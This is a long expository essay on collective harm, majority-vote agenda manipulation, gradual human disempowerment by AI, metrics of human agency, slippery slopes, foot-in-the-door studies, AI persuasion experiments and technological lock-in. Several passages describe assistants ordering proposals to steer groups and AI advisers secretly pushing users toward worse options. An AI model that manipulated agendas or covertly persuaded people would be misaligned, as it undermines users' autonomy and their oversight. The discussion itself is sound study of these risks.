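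Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks what makes someone a member of that group. If a torturer's press makes no difference to the pain, he can say that his press isn't one of the acts that cause the pain. She notes that Parfit tried to define membership more exactly but later admitted that his definitions left out the acts he wanted to condemn. The philosopher Christopher Kutz defines membership by intention, so that people share responsibility for a project they mean to take part in. That definition may fit the torturers, but drivers who pollute the air and people who each book a table have no joint project.

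### Whether one contribution makes a difference

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that we don't need to appeal to groups to explain why such acts are wrong. He defends consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right, and he thinks each person's act has bad enough expected results to make it wrong.

His main example is buying a chicken. A butcher waits until he has sold about 25 chickens, then orders another crate of 25. Most purchases therefore change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a new bird after each sale. The crate size cancels out, so the customer doesn't need to know it.

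The same reasoning applies to the restaurant tables. Suppose a request usually causes no loss to anyone, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pushing the town's booking system past some limit, causing a loss of 2 to every user. The expected loss to each user is still 0.002. An assistant that dismissed the risk as negligible would be making an arithmetic mistake.

Kagan's calculation depends on the chance that the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home. Someone who knows in advance that 66 others will buy a chicken can therefore buy one without causing any suffering, and Kagan accepts that consequentialists have no objection to that purchase. But a customer may not need to know the exact number. If a shop reliably sells between 60 and 70 chickens a day, no customer there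 has any chance of completing a crate.

The torturers seem to be a harder case, since no press of the button appears to trigger anything. Kagan denies that a case can exist in which no press makes a difference. Suppose someone asks a victim whether he is in pain. With no current he answers no, and at the thousandth setting he answers yes. If every setting felt exactly like the one before, he would still answer no at the thousandth. So at least one setting must feel different from the one before, and each torturer risks being the one who causes the change. Like Arntzenius and McCarthy, Kagan allows that the difference may show only in how often the victim reports discomfort. He adds that the victim might notice it only by comparing both settings with no current.

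In *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) summarizes her two replies. The first is that in some cases one act has no chance of making a difference. Her counterexamples are sorites series, in which no single press need take the victim from discomfort to pain. The second is that even where there is a chance, it can be so tiny that for practical purposes the act makes no difference. For this she cites Budolfson, who has criticized the expected-harm argument separately from his work on the self-torturer.

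The dispute isn't settled. Gunnemyr (2024, *Making a vague difference*) thinks Nefsky exposes serious gaps in Kagan's argument but doesn't show that Kagan's conclusion is false. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* considers cases with no sharp threshold, where there may be no fact about whether one more contribution plays any part in the harm.

The answer matters much less for a company that runs an assistant. A user can plausibly say that one request for a table makes no difference, but a company that decides how its assistant will treat such requests decides all 1,000 together, and the town loses 1,000 as a result. This changes if rival assistants will make the bookings anyway. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that when everyone else is certain to cause a harm, one person achieves nothing by "cooperating" alone. A company in that position is like one of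 the fishermen and needs an agreement with its rivals.

### Three voters and four plans

Asking everybody to vote before each step does not always prevent this problem. A group can approve a series of changes, one vote at a time, and end up with an outcome that every member thinks is worse than where they started.

Suppose three colleagues share an assistant that changes their plan whenever a majority approves. The colleagues rank the four possible plans as follows.

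| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x | y | b | a |
| Voter 2 | a | x | y | b |
| Voter 3 | b | a | x | y |

Three voters start with plan x. The assistant proposes a, and voters 2 and 3 approve. It proposes b in place of a, and voters 1 and 3 approve. It then proposes y in place of b, and voters 1 and 2 approve. Three majority votes have moved the group from x to y, and each voter has lost only once, yet all three prefer x to y.

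Each colleague has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a loop, like Alex's preferences about computers, so the order of the questions can determine the answer. If the colleagues start at x and the assistant proposes each of the other three plans once, it can do so in six different orders.

| Order of proposals | Final plan |
|---|---|
| a, b, y | y |
| a, y, b | b |
| y, a, b | b |
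| b, a, y | a |
| b, y, a | a |
| y, b, a | a |

The same voters, with the same rankings, vote honestly in every row. An assistant that chose the order for an innocent reason, such as keeping it alphabetical, would still have determined which plan won.

A final vote between the latest plan and the original would help. The group would reject y unanimously and b by two votes to one, restoring x in both cases. But it would keep a, because voters 2 and 3 prefer a to x. The order of the earlier questions would therefore still decide whether the group ended up with a or x.

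### What McKelvey proved

With four plans, the person who sets the order has a limited choice. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that the choice can be unlimited when the options vary along more than one dimension.

For example, three colleagues are revising last year's budget for travel and training. Ana wants no change, Ben wants $4,000 more for travel, and Cleo wants $3,000 more for training. Each prefers budgets closer to their own favourite, measured in a straight line on a graph with travel on one axis and training on the other. They begin with $1,000 more for each item, and an assistant proposes six changes.

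| Proposal | Travel, change from last year | Training, change from last year | Who prefers it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +$1,000 | +$1,000 | – |
| 1 | +$2,100 | +$2,500 | Ben and Cleo |
| 2 | +$2,100 | −$2,400 | Ana and Ben |
| 3 | −$2,000 | −$2,400 | Ana and Cleo |
| 4 | +$4,600 | +$6,400 | Ben and Cleo |
| 5 | +$4,600 | −$6,300 | Ana and Ben |
| 6 | −$4,500 | −$6,300 | Ana and Cleo |

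After six majority votes, the group has cut travel by $4,500 and training by $6,300, although nobody wanted to cut either. The final budget is more than three times as far from each person's preferred budget as the first one was.

A proposer can draw a line through two colleagues' favourite budgets and suggest a budget just short of the current one's mirror image on the other side. Both colleagues gain slightly and approve, however much the third loses. Repeating this with each pair in turn pushes the budget further and further out.

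McKelvey's theorem applies when three or more people choose by simple majority among options that vary along at least two dimensions, and each person prefers options nearer to their own favourite, as the three colleagues do. Under these conditions, if every option loses to some other option, a finite chain of proposals connects any option to any other, and a majority prefers each proposal to the one before it. An option that loses to no other is rare, because no line through it can have more than half the voters' favourites on one side. For three voters, such an option exists only if their favourites lie on a single straight line. If the colleagues disagreed only about travel, the middle person's favourite would beat every other option, so the group would never vote to move away from it.

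Someone who knows the voters' preferences and controls the order of the questions can therefore lead them to any option. This works only if the voters judge each proposal solely against the current option. If Ben had foreseen the sixth budget, he could have voted against the first. The theorem proves only that a path exists, so it gives no reason to expect that proposals made in no particular order will lead far from the starting point. The theorem matters for assistants because many of them draft the options, learn what people like and decide what to ask next. An assistant trained to win approval for its next proposal would have the required knowledge of preferences and control over the order of questions, even if nobody intended it to lead the group anywhere.

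### Gradual disempowerment

The colleagues kept their votes throughout. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a long series of sensible decisions to delegate work to AI could leave people with no influence.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy, culture and the state. They think these systems serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human work and thought. Workers had received about 60 percent of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70 percent of it, so an economy that didn't serve people would have lost its workforce and most of its customers. They think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy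 without it.

AI could remove firms' and governments' dependence on people one decision at a time. A firm that hands work to AI may be able to operate faster and more cheaply, and take business from one that keeps close human oversight. Each firm therefore has reason to delegate, whatever the others do. As workers lose income, they also lose influence as customers. Young people see less point in learning skills that AI will soon have, which gives firms even more reason to delegate. A government that raises its money by taxing AI profits has less need to keep its citizens content.

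People might try to protect themselves by using one system to correct another, for instance by passing laws to preserve jobs. But companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use some of the money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people live comfortably but make few of the decisions that shape the economy, and a severe one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities. They think the severe outcome could lead to human extinction.

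None of this requires an AI system to disobey or seek power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system do what its designers intend isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Their argument depends on a chain of conditional claims, most of which describe familiar kinds of pressure. It is much less certain how strong these pressures would be, and whether they would all push the same way for long enough.

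### A loyal assistant for everyone

One possible answer is to give each person an assistant loyal to them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that can represent people's interests. But one of them argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that such delegates would help only somewhat, because companies and governments will have assistants too.

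Companies currently rely on human thinking, so a person who sues one has some chance of outwitting its lawyers. If both sides think with AI, the side that can pay for more computing power will probably win. The post also predicts that a company's AI systems will work together easily because they share its aims and information, while a million people's assistants will each have different aims. It proposes relying on a state that protects its citizens' power, with personal assistants as a supplement.

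Readers of the post disagreed about how bad this would be. One replied that assistants with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies wouldn't have all the advantage. Another proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful assistant and have the assistants debate under fixed rules, like a parliament. That would deal with unequal computing power, but McKelvey's theorem would still apply, and someone would have to decide the order of business.

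Critics of the original paper say its scenarios are too vague to assess. Some think a few people using AI to seize power is more likely than everyone losing it. Defenders reply that gradual change makes the two hard to tell apart, since a company that expands to keep up with its rivals could be seizing power or just surviving. That is a fair point about how the two outcomes might come about, but it doesn't supply the missing detail, so the complaint about vagueness still seems right.

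Critics also doubt that people would let it happen. If assistants are loyal and wise, people can ask them where a policy will lead, and choose another if the answer is that everyone will lose their influence. In the restaurant example, however, a perfectly honest assistant could tell all 1,000 users that they were heading for −1, and each would still gain 0.998 by asking. To avoid that outcome, they would need an agreement that bound everyone. Defenders of the paper accept that the main question is whether people can make such agreements. If AI makes them easier to make, people may avoid the outcome, but if they stay hard to make, people may bring it about even though they see it coming.

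AI could make agreements much easier to reach, since it can consult huge numbers of people and draft terms that suit them. But Parfit noticed that arranging a solution often creates another dilemma of the same kind. Everyone benefits from the agreement whether or not they helped arrange it, so each person would rather leave the work to others. He thought this second dilemma was minor in well-organized democracies, where people can vote for a solution once they understand the original problem, but serious where a ruling group opposes the solution. If he is right, loyal assistants will help most while people's votes still affect what is decided.

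A terrible outcome for users doesn't prove that their assistants were disloyal. People often want something now that conflicts with what they will want later, and some would rather not hear about the conflict. An assistant that follows the present wish can be loyal in one clear sense and still help its user towards an outcome the user will hate.

### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to make the loss of influence measurable. Their work began, according to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), with Boudreaux wondering how people would know that they were starting to lose their agency, meaning here their ability to make decisions and shape the future. (RAND is an American policy research organization.)

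The model uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups decide. Its basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a set of members who get their way on a choice whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a five-member committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of them.

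Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions (how the power to decide is spread across different groups), the size of the minimal coalitions, and the composition of those minimal coalitions, including how many members are human.

They also describe three pathways by which AI can reduce human agency. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people hold deciding roles. If the committee shrinks from five people to three, the ten minimal trios become three minimal pairs, so the change shows in both the number and the size of the coalitions. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain deciding power themselves, as when the committee keeps five seats but replaces its human members with AI systems one at a time.

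| People | AI systems | Trios of people only | Mixed trios | Trios of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three members, so someone who tracked only their number and size would miss the change in who belongs to them. The first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, and the third removes the last one, so people can no longer decide by themselves. Each replacement changes only one seat, and the committee might have a good reason for each. The table treats the AI systems as independent. If two of them ran on the same model and always agreed, they would need only one person on their side to win any vote.

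The third pathway is *AI agenda control*, in which AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide. In the example of the four plans, all three voters were human and any two could win any vote, but the order of the questions still determined the result. To detect this, someone would need to record who drafts and orders the options as well as who votes on them.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far an institution is from that point, because by the time it gets there, the skills and institutions that people would need to regain control may no longer exist. The coalition could consist of a few powerful people, so the end state also covers the outcome that critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* think more likely. The end state is alarming only when the coalition leaves most people out,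 since a committee that requires unanimity also has a single minimal coalition, made up of all its members, and none of them has lost their say.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend setting minimum levels of human participation in areas such as government, military decisions and critical infrastructure, and checking regularly whether an organization could still return decisions to people. On the committee of five, a rule that people must always hold a majority would allow two replacements and forbid the third.

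The model is easiest to apply where there is a known procedure for making decisions. Markets have no list of members, and much of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose comes from being needed as workers, which does not give them a vote. Membership can also overstate a person's influence, since an official who signs whatever the system recommends still counts as a human member of every coalition he belongs to. A count of coalitions therefore needs to be accompanied by evidence of how often their human members say no.

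## When one approved step makes the next likelier

In the model of the five-member committee, replacing the first member with an AI system had no effect on the chance of a second replacement. In a real office it might well raise that chance, because the remaining members would have got used to an AI colleague and somebody would already have bought and installed the software. People who warn that an acceptable step will lead to an unacceptable one are making a slippery-slope argument. Such arguments have a poor reputation, partly because the name covers two different arguments that need different support.

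### Two arguments with one name

Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, credit Douglas Walton with distinguishing four types of slippery-slope argument: sorites, precedent, causal, and a combination of all three. For a series of requests, the sorites and causal types matter most.

The sorites argument about a heap of sand is that nobody can draw a line between neighbouring steps, so the two ends must be alike. By the same reasoning, if the 10,000-word report is complete, so is a version 2 percent shorter, and after fifty such cuts so is the 3,642-word version. People use this argument to defend the last step because the first was fine, or to attack the first step because the last would be terrible.

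This argument is flawed because the same reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone starts with a 3,642-word version that is plainly too thin and assumes that restoring a single cut never makes a thin report adequate. After fifty restorations, they would have to conclude that the original is too thin. The original can't be both complete and too thin, so a small change must matter somewhere along the chain, and the first and last versions needn't be alike.

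People can set a limit even where there is no natural place for one. Countries set a voting age although judgment develops gradually. A user can set a minimum of 6,000 words while admitting that 5,990 would have done just as well.

In the causal version of the argument, taking one step raises the chance of the next, even when the steps are easy to tell apart. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) uses "slippery slope" for any case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. He thinks people should ask whether other voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw a line between A and B, rather than whether one can be drawn. When one person makes all the requests, the "others" include that same person a month later, who may be in a hurry and looking at a different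 draft.

Someone who argues that A caused B has to prove more than that B followed A. In 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that there was a slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. She said the commission's main concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. Volokh closes his article with the two news reports, which together look like a slippery slope. But opinion turned against smoking in many places during those years, and Princeton might have passed the ban anyway.

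The relevant figure is therefore how much A raises the chance of B. If B has a 30 percent chance after A and a 25 percent chance without it, A adds only 5 percentage points. If B would do 100 units of harm, that increase adds 5 units of expected harm to A, and A is still worth doing if it brings a benefit of 10 units.

### Ten links at 90 percent

Most slippery slopes that people worry about have several steps, and the chance of reaching the end is the product of the chances at each step. If there are ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of reaching the end is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

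| Chance at each link | Chance of completing 10 links | Chance of completing 50 links |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |

Someone who claims that a ten-link chain is 90 percent likely to reach its end must show that each link is about 99 percent likely to hold. That takes evidence about each link, which a vivid description of the outcome doesn't provide. This arithmetic is a good reply to people who say that the first step *will* lead to disaster, but a much weaker one to people who say that it might, since a 35 percent chance of something terrible can be reason enough to refuse.

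The chance that a user approves every step is the product of the approval rates at each step, with each rate measured only among users who approved all the earlier ones. It is easy to use the wrong rates. If half of an assistant's users approve everything and the other half have an 80 percent chance of approving each step, 90 percent of users approve the first step. Applying that rate to all ten steps gives 35 percent, but 55 percent of users approve all ten, because the half who approve everything never drop out.

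In this example, the approval rate among remaining users rises from 90 percent at the first step to 98 percent at the tenth, although no user has become more likely to say yes. A company that saw these figures could easily conclude that each approval encouraged the next. To test this, it would have to follow the same users over time or, better, randomly vary the early steps.

A user can reach the end of a long series even if approving one step doesn't make the next more likely. If the user has a steady 99 percent chance of approving each 2 percent cut, the chance of approving all fifty is 61 percent. That chance would be higher if each approval made the next more likely.

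### How one decision can bring on another

Volokh grants that slippery slopes would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time and always preferred a moderate policy to the extreme they liked least. He describes several ways real voters differ from this, four of which are relevant to a series of requests.

An approved step can make the next one likelier by lowering its cost. Volokh imagines a town deciding whether to put video cameras on its street lamps. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60 percent want cameras with both. In each of the last two groups, three voters in ten would vote no because they think the cameras cost too much. A proposal for the full system would get 42 percent and fail. A proposal for plain cameras gets 56 percent and passes. A few years later, the town has already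 paid for the cameras, so the objection to their cost disappears and face recognition passes with 60 percent.

Nobody in the town changed their mind about surveillance. The first proposal passed only because voters who wanted nothing more than plain cameras supplied 14 of its 56 points. Similarly, a user who would never have spent a weekend setting up automatic payments can get them with a single request once an assistant has put all their bills in one spreadsheet for some other reason.

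Decisions can also change attitudes. Most people know little about the drug peyote except that it is illegal. Volokh thinks they can reasonably take that as evidence that it is dangerous, since Congress presumably consulted experts. A law can therefore increase support for further laws that rest on the same justification. He expects this to happen most where people have no strong views and the issue looks complicated, though he calls these conjectures unproven. A user who thinks "I've been letting it do this for weeks, so it must be all right" is reasoning the same way, but with less justification, because the user may never have checked.

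Another mechanism is tolerance of small changes. Volokh's example is a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which are rare. Nobody claims that the ban would do much for or against gun rights, so most people don't bother to form an opinion and defer to politicians or groups they usually trust. Anyone who fights hard over such a small matter looks like an extremist. Few reporters would still cover the sixth or seventh step in a sequence. This mechanism comes closest to the fifty cuts, because checking what has gone from a draft can seem like too much trouble for a 2 percent cut.

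Finally, one approved step can create momentum for the next. After the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, in 1991, Congressman Charles Schumer announced that the National Rifle Association had lost its stranglehold on Congress. Legislators can only guess how much defying a lobby will hurt them, and a defeat is evidence that the lobby is weaker than it looked. Some may then vote against it on the next bill without changing their views about guns. Momentum matters little for a person working alone, but it could affect a team. An employee who sees colleagues lose two arguments about handing work to an assistant may not bother to start a third.

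Volokh supports most of this with hypothetical cases based on real controversies, and he says the subject badly needs empirical research. He lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation but finds only two fairly plausible. In both, registration makes confiscation easier to carry out without changing anyone's attitude.

He also points out that fear of slippery slopes can block good policies. Most people may want A, but if enough of them fear that it will lead to B, they will vote it down. A firm barrier against B can prevent this. Gun owners who were sure of a constitutional right to keep their guns could accept registration more easily. Similarly, a user who has told an assistant never to go below 6,000 words can approve a cut to 8,000 without worrying that later cuts will go too far.

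### A foot in the door

Psychologists have tested the causal claim directly by making a small request of some people and then seeing whether they are more likely to grant a large one. The best-known experiments are in Freedman and Fraser's *Compliance without Pressure* (1966). Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* goes through their original figures.

In one experiment, callers contacted 156 women in Palo Alto, California, picked at random from the telephone directory. Some were asked a few questions about household soaps, which they answered if they agreed to take part. Others agreed to answer, but the caller said he was only lining up respondents and didn't ask the questions. A third group only heard a description of the organization and the survey. Three days later, a caller asked all of these women, and a group nobody had called before, to let five or six men into their homes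 for two hours to list their household products.

| First contact | Agreed to the home visit |
|---|---|
| Request to answer questions, which the caller then asked | 52.8% |
| Request to answer questions, which the caller never asked | 33.3% |
| Description of the organization only | 27.8% |
| None | 22% |

The percentages include everyone in each group, whether or not they agreed to the small request. Only about two thirds of the women who received that request said yes, and nobody who refused it accepted the visit, so about 79 percent of those who answered the questions must have agreed to the visit. The 22 percent should be compared with the figure for the whole group, not with the 79 percent, because women who agree to a survey are probably more obliging to begin with. The difference of about 31 points between the whole groups is good evidence that the first request had an effect.

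In the other experiment, which involved 112 people, researchers asked residents to put a very large, badly lettered road-safety sign in their front gardens for a week or more. Fewer than 20 percent of those with no earlier contact agreed. Among residents who had been asked two weeks before to display a three-inch road-safety sign, 76 percent agreed to the large one. Others had first received a small request that differed in topic, task or both, such as signing a petition to keep California beautiful, and 47 percent of them agreed to the large sign. Different researchers made the second request, so people weren't simply being consistent towards someone they had already helped.

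These experiments are small and old. As Macmillan Learning remarks, it is hard to imagine anyone now letting six strange men into their home because of a phone call, so an exact replication might fail for reasons unrelated to the theory.

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a better estimate of the size of the effect. It combined 37 results from studies in which both requests were for help with something worthwhile. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.59. Under a standard conversion, this would raise agreement from 22 percent to about 39 percent, with an interval of 32 to 45 percent. That rise is substantial, but only about half the rise in the original survey experiment. One of the tests for missing unpublished studies suggested that some were missing, so Ferguson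 and colleagues warn that the true effect could be smaller.

The effect also seems to be confined to requests of this kind. When Ferguson and colleagues looked at other studies in which people did, recalled or imagined one good deed and then had the chance to do another, the average effect was close to zero. Some studies even suggested that a good deed makes people more willing to behave badly afterwards, though that result may be largely due to selective publication. The experiments also stop after two requests, so they don't show whether the effect grows over fifty.

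### From small wrongs to larger ones

Two well-known papers come closer to examining a gradual series. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported in 2009 that people whose job in a laboratory task was to catch cheating were less likely to object when someone else's conduct worsened gradually than when it worsened all at once. In 2015 David Welsh and colleagues reported four studies, each with several rounds, in which people gradually behaved worse as the temptation grew in small stages. Welsh's team attributed this to the excuses people make for each small wrong, which they can then use for a slightly larger one.

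Gino and Bazerman's task closely resembles per-step approval, but the finding needs independent confirmation more than most findings do. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed misconduct in other research, which she denies.

The wider evidence on small wrongs gives the theory little support. In a second analysis, Ferguson and colleagues combined 132 results from 14,443 people who had done, recalled or imagined something bad. They found no reliable tendency to behave badly again under any of the conditions they examined. When people then had a chance to do something good, they tended to make up for the first act, with an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations.

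This counts against the idea that people who have done one small wrong will generally go on to another. It doesn't refute the 2015 studies, because they tested a temptation that grew over several rounds, and a gradual build-up may matter in a way that a single first offence does not. Users who ask for shorter reports aren't doing anything wrong, so they have no guilt to explain away or make up for. The finding about people who check a gradually changing series is more relevant to them.

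### Eight weeks of hidden argument

If small influences reliably built on each other, an assistant that talked to someone every day should be able to change their opinions a lot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

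Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. Even if the hidden effect had kept growing at the same rate, it would have taken about 85 weeks to match the conversation.

Secrecy doesn't seem to explain the weak result. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues. In it, 233 people consulted AI advisers about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Advisers that secretly aimed to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and most people still called them helpful. Openness doesn't explain why the single conversation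 did so well, either. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested.

A likelier explanation is the amount of argument people met at one time. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers over 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, apparently mainly because they could produce more information faster. Coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. A chatbot that waits for economic policy to come up, then slips in a remark while helping with something else, loses most of that advantage. The people choosing a fitness tracker, by contrast, had asked for advice on the very subject the adviser meant to mislead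 them about.

An economic policy may seldom come up in eight weeks of recipes and emails, so the stealth experiment leaves open what would happen if the pushes were frequent. It does show that a chatbot can have daily access to someone without influencing them daily. Velez and colleagues add that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so survey experiments that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds strong effects in studies but no evidence of them in real campaigns.

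### When small pushes add up

Small pushes also fade. In a set of election experiments that *AI chatbots can persuade voters* discusses, about a third of the effect of a conversation remained a month later. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, also found effects that lasted a month. Fading limits how far repeated pushes can move anyone. Suppose each push moves a person by *p*, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next push. After many pushes the total approaches

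p + pr + pr² + … = p/(1 − r).

If a third of each push survives for thirty days and the fading is steady, the limit depends on how often the pushes come.

| Time between pushes | Share left when the next push comes | Greatest total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33% | 1.5 pushes |
| 7 days | 77% | 4.4 pushes |
| 1 day | 96% | 28 pushes |
| Any, with no fading | 100% | No limit |

Someone who hears the same argument once a month will never move much further than they did the first time. Daily arguments could move them a long way if they all favored the same side and each worked as well as the first. In practice, people also hear opposing arguments, and the tenth repetition of a point is probably less persuasive than the first.

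Edits to a document belong in the bottom row, because each cut remains in place when the next is made. The town's cameras belong there too, since they stay up even if voters change their minds about them. A series of approved steps can therefore lead much further from the starting point than a series of arguments, even if no approval changes the user's attitudes at all. The user only has to keep approving steps at a fairly steady rate.

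The series will go faster if each approval also makes the next one more likely. Each step might make the next easier, or the user might take earlier approvals as proof that someone has checked. Even a user who puts the report aside for a month and regains some sense of how long it should be will come back to the same shortened draft.

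## Early choices that become too costly to undo

A user who regrets having a report shortened can go back to the original if someone kept it, but other early choices are harder to reverse because people build on them. An office that has trained its staff on one system and bought equipment for it may keep that system even when a rival is better, because switching would cost more than it would bring in. Since the 1980s, economists have argued about how this kind of lock-in arises and whether it often leaves people with something worse than they could have had.

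### Increasing returns

A technology has *increasing returns* if each adoption makes it more attractive to the next person. This can happen because engineers learn from experience, as they did once the first supersonic aircraft were flying. Users may also benefit from each other directly. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge when more connecting lines use it. Other technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for instance, gets more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites.

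In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Arthur (1983) imagined an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it, whether or not it is the better side. A dog running into the road on the first morning could permanently determine which side everyone uses. After that, no driver gains by switching alone, and a small reward for switching would persuade nobody.

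### Eleven sensible choices

Arthur's model is best known from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). In the model, people choose between two technologies one at a time. Each person must choose when their old equipment wears out, so nobody can wait, and each keeps what they chose. Their payoff depends on how many people adopted the same technology before them, and later adoptions don't change it.

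Suppose technology A is worth 10 + *n* to a new adopter and technology B is worth 4 + 3*n*, where *n* is the number of earlier adopters of that technology. The first person can get 10 from A or 4 from B, and picks A. The second can get 11 from A or 4 from B, and also picks A. Everyone after them does the same, so nobody adopts B, although its value would rise three times as fast with each adopter.

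| Number of adopters | Last one's payoff if all choose A | Last one's payoff if all choose B | Total if all choose A | Total if all choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 13 | 46 | 34 |
| 7 | 16 | 22 | 91 | 91 |
| 11 | 20 | 34 | 165 | 209 |
| 20 | 29 | 61 | 390 | 650 |

Eleven adopters of A get 165 in total, while eleven adopters of B would have got 209. Yet each adopter of A chose the option that gave them more at the time. After ten adoptions of A, for example, a newcomer gets 20 from A and only 4 from B.

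If all eleven had chosen B, the first three would have lost a total of 12, the fourth would have done equally well, and the last seven would have gained a total of 56. The first three have no reason to accept that loss for strangers. A single person making all eleven choices would give up 12 early on to gain 56 later, but only if they looked ahead. Someone who compared only the payoffs from the next choice would take A every time and end up with a total of 165.

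The cost of changing course rises quickly. At the start, a sponsor who favoured B could pay the first newcomer a little over 6 to choose it, the second a little over 3 and the third a token sum. People would then choose B without payment, so the sponsor would spend just over 9 in total. After ten adoptions of A, the sponsor would have to pay six newcomers in a row, at a total cost of just over 51. Arthur concluded that small subsidies have no effect once a technology is locked in, while a large enough one will eventually drive out the leading technology.

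### A queue in random order

In Arthur's fuller model, two types of adopter with different tastes arrive in random order. Suppose half prefer technology A and half prefer technology B. Each adopter values their favourite 9 points more than the other, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 points to its value.

Until one technology leads by five, everyone follows their own taste, so each arrival raises or lowers A's lead by one, like a coin toss. Once A leads by five, the extra 10 it offers outweighs the 9 that people who prefer B would get from B, so they choose A too. From then on, A's lead only grows. The same happens for B if it gets five ahead.

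Before either technology locks in, the chance that A will win is

(A's lead + 5) / 10.

Technology A starts with a 50 percent chance of taking the whole market. If the first person in the queue happens to prefer A, that chance rises to 60 percent, and if the first three do, it rises to 80 percent. On average, the market locks in to one technology after 25 people have arrived. Someone who knew everybody's tastes and every payoff, but not the order of arrival, could predict that one technology would take the whole market but not which one.

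The order of adoption matters much less without increasing returns. If a technology's payoff stayed the same or fell as it spread, Arthur's two technologies would each end up with about half the market, whoever chose first. Even increasing returns don't guarantee lock-in, because both technologies can survive if the benefits of popularity eventually level off.

In this example the two technologies are equally good, so neither result would be a mistake, whereas lock-in to A in the earlier example left eleven people 44 worse off. An outcome that depended on chance may therefore be perfectly good, and showing that people ended up with the wrong technology requires separate evidence.

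### What adopters know

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that Arthur's adopters can be trapped only if they know oddly little. With a telephone or a file format, early users also benefit when others join later. If the payoffs worked that way here, eleven users of B would end up with 34 each, and eleven users of A with 20 each. Anyone who knew this and expected ten others to join would choose B, and would expect the others to do the same.

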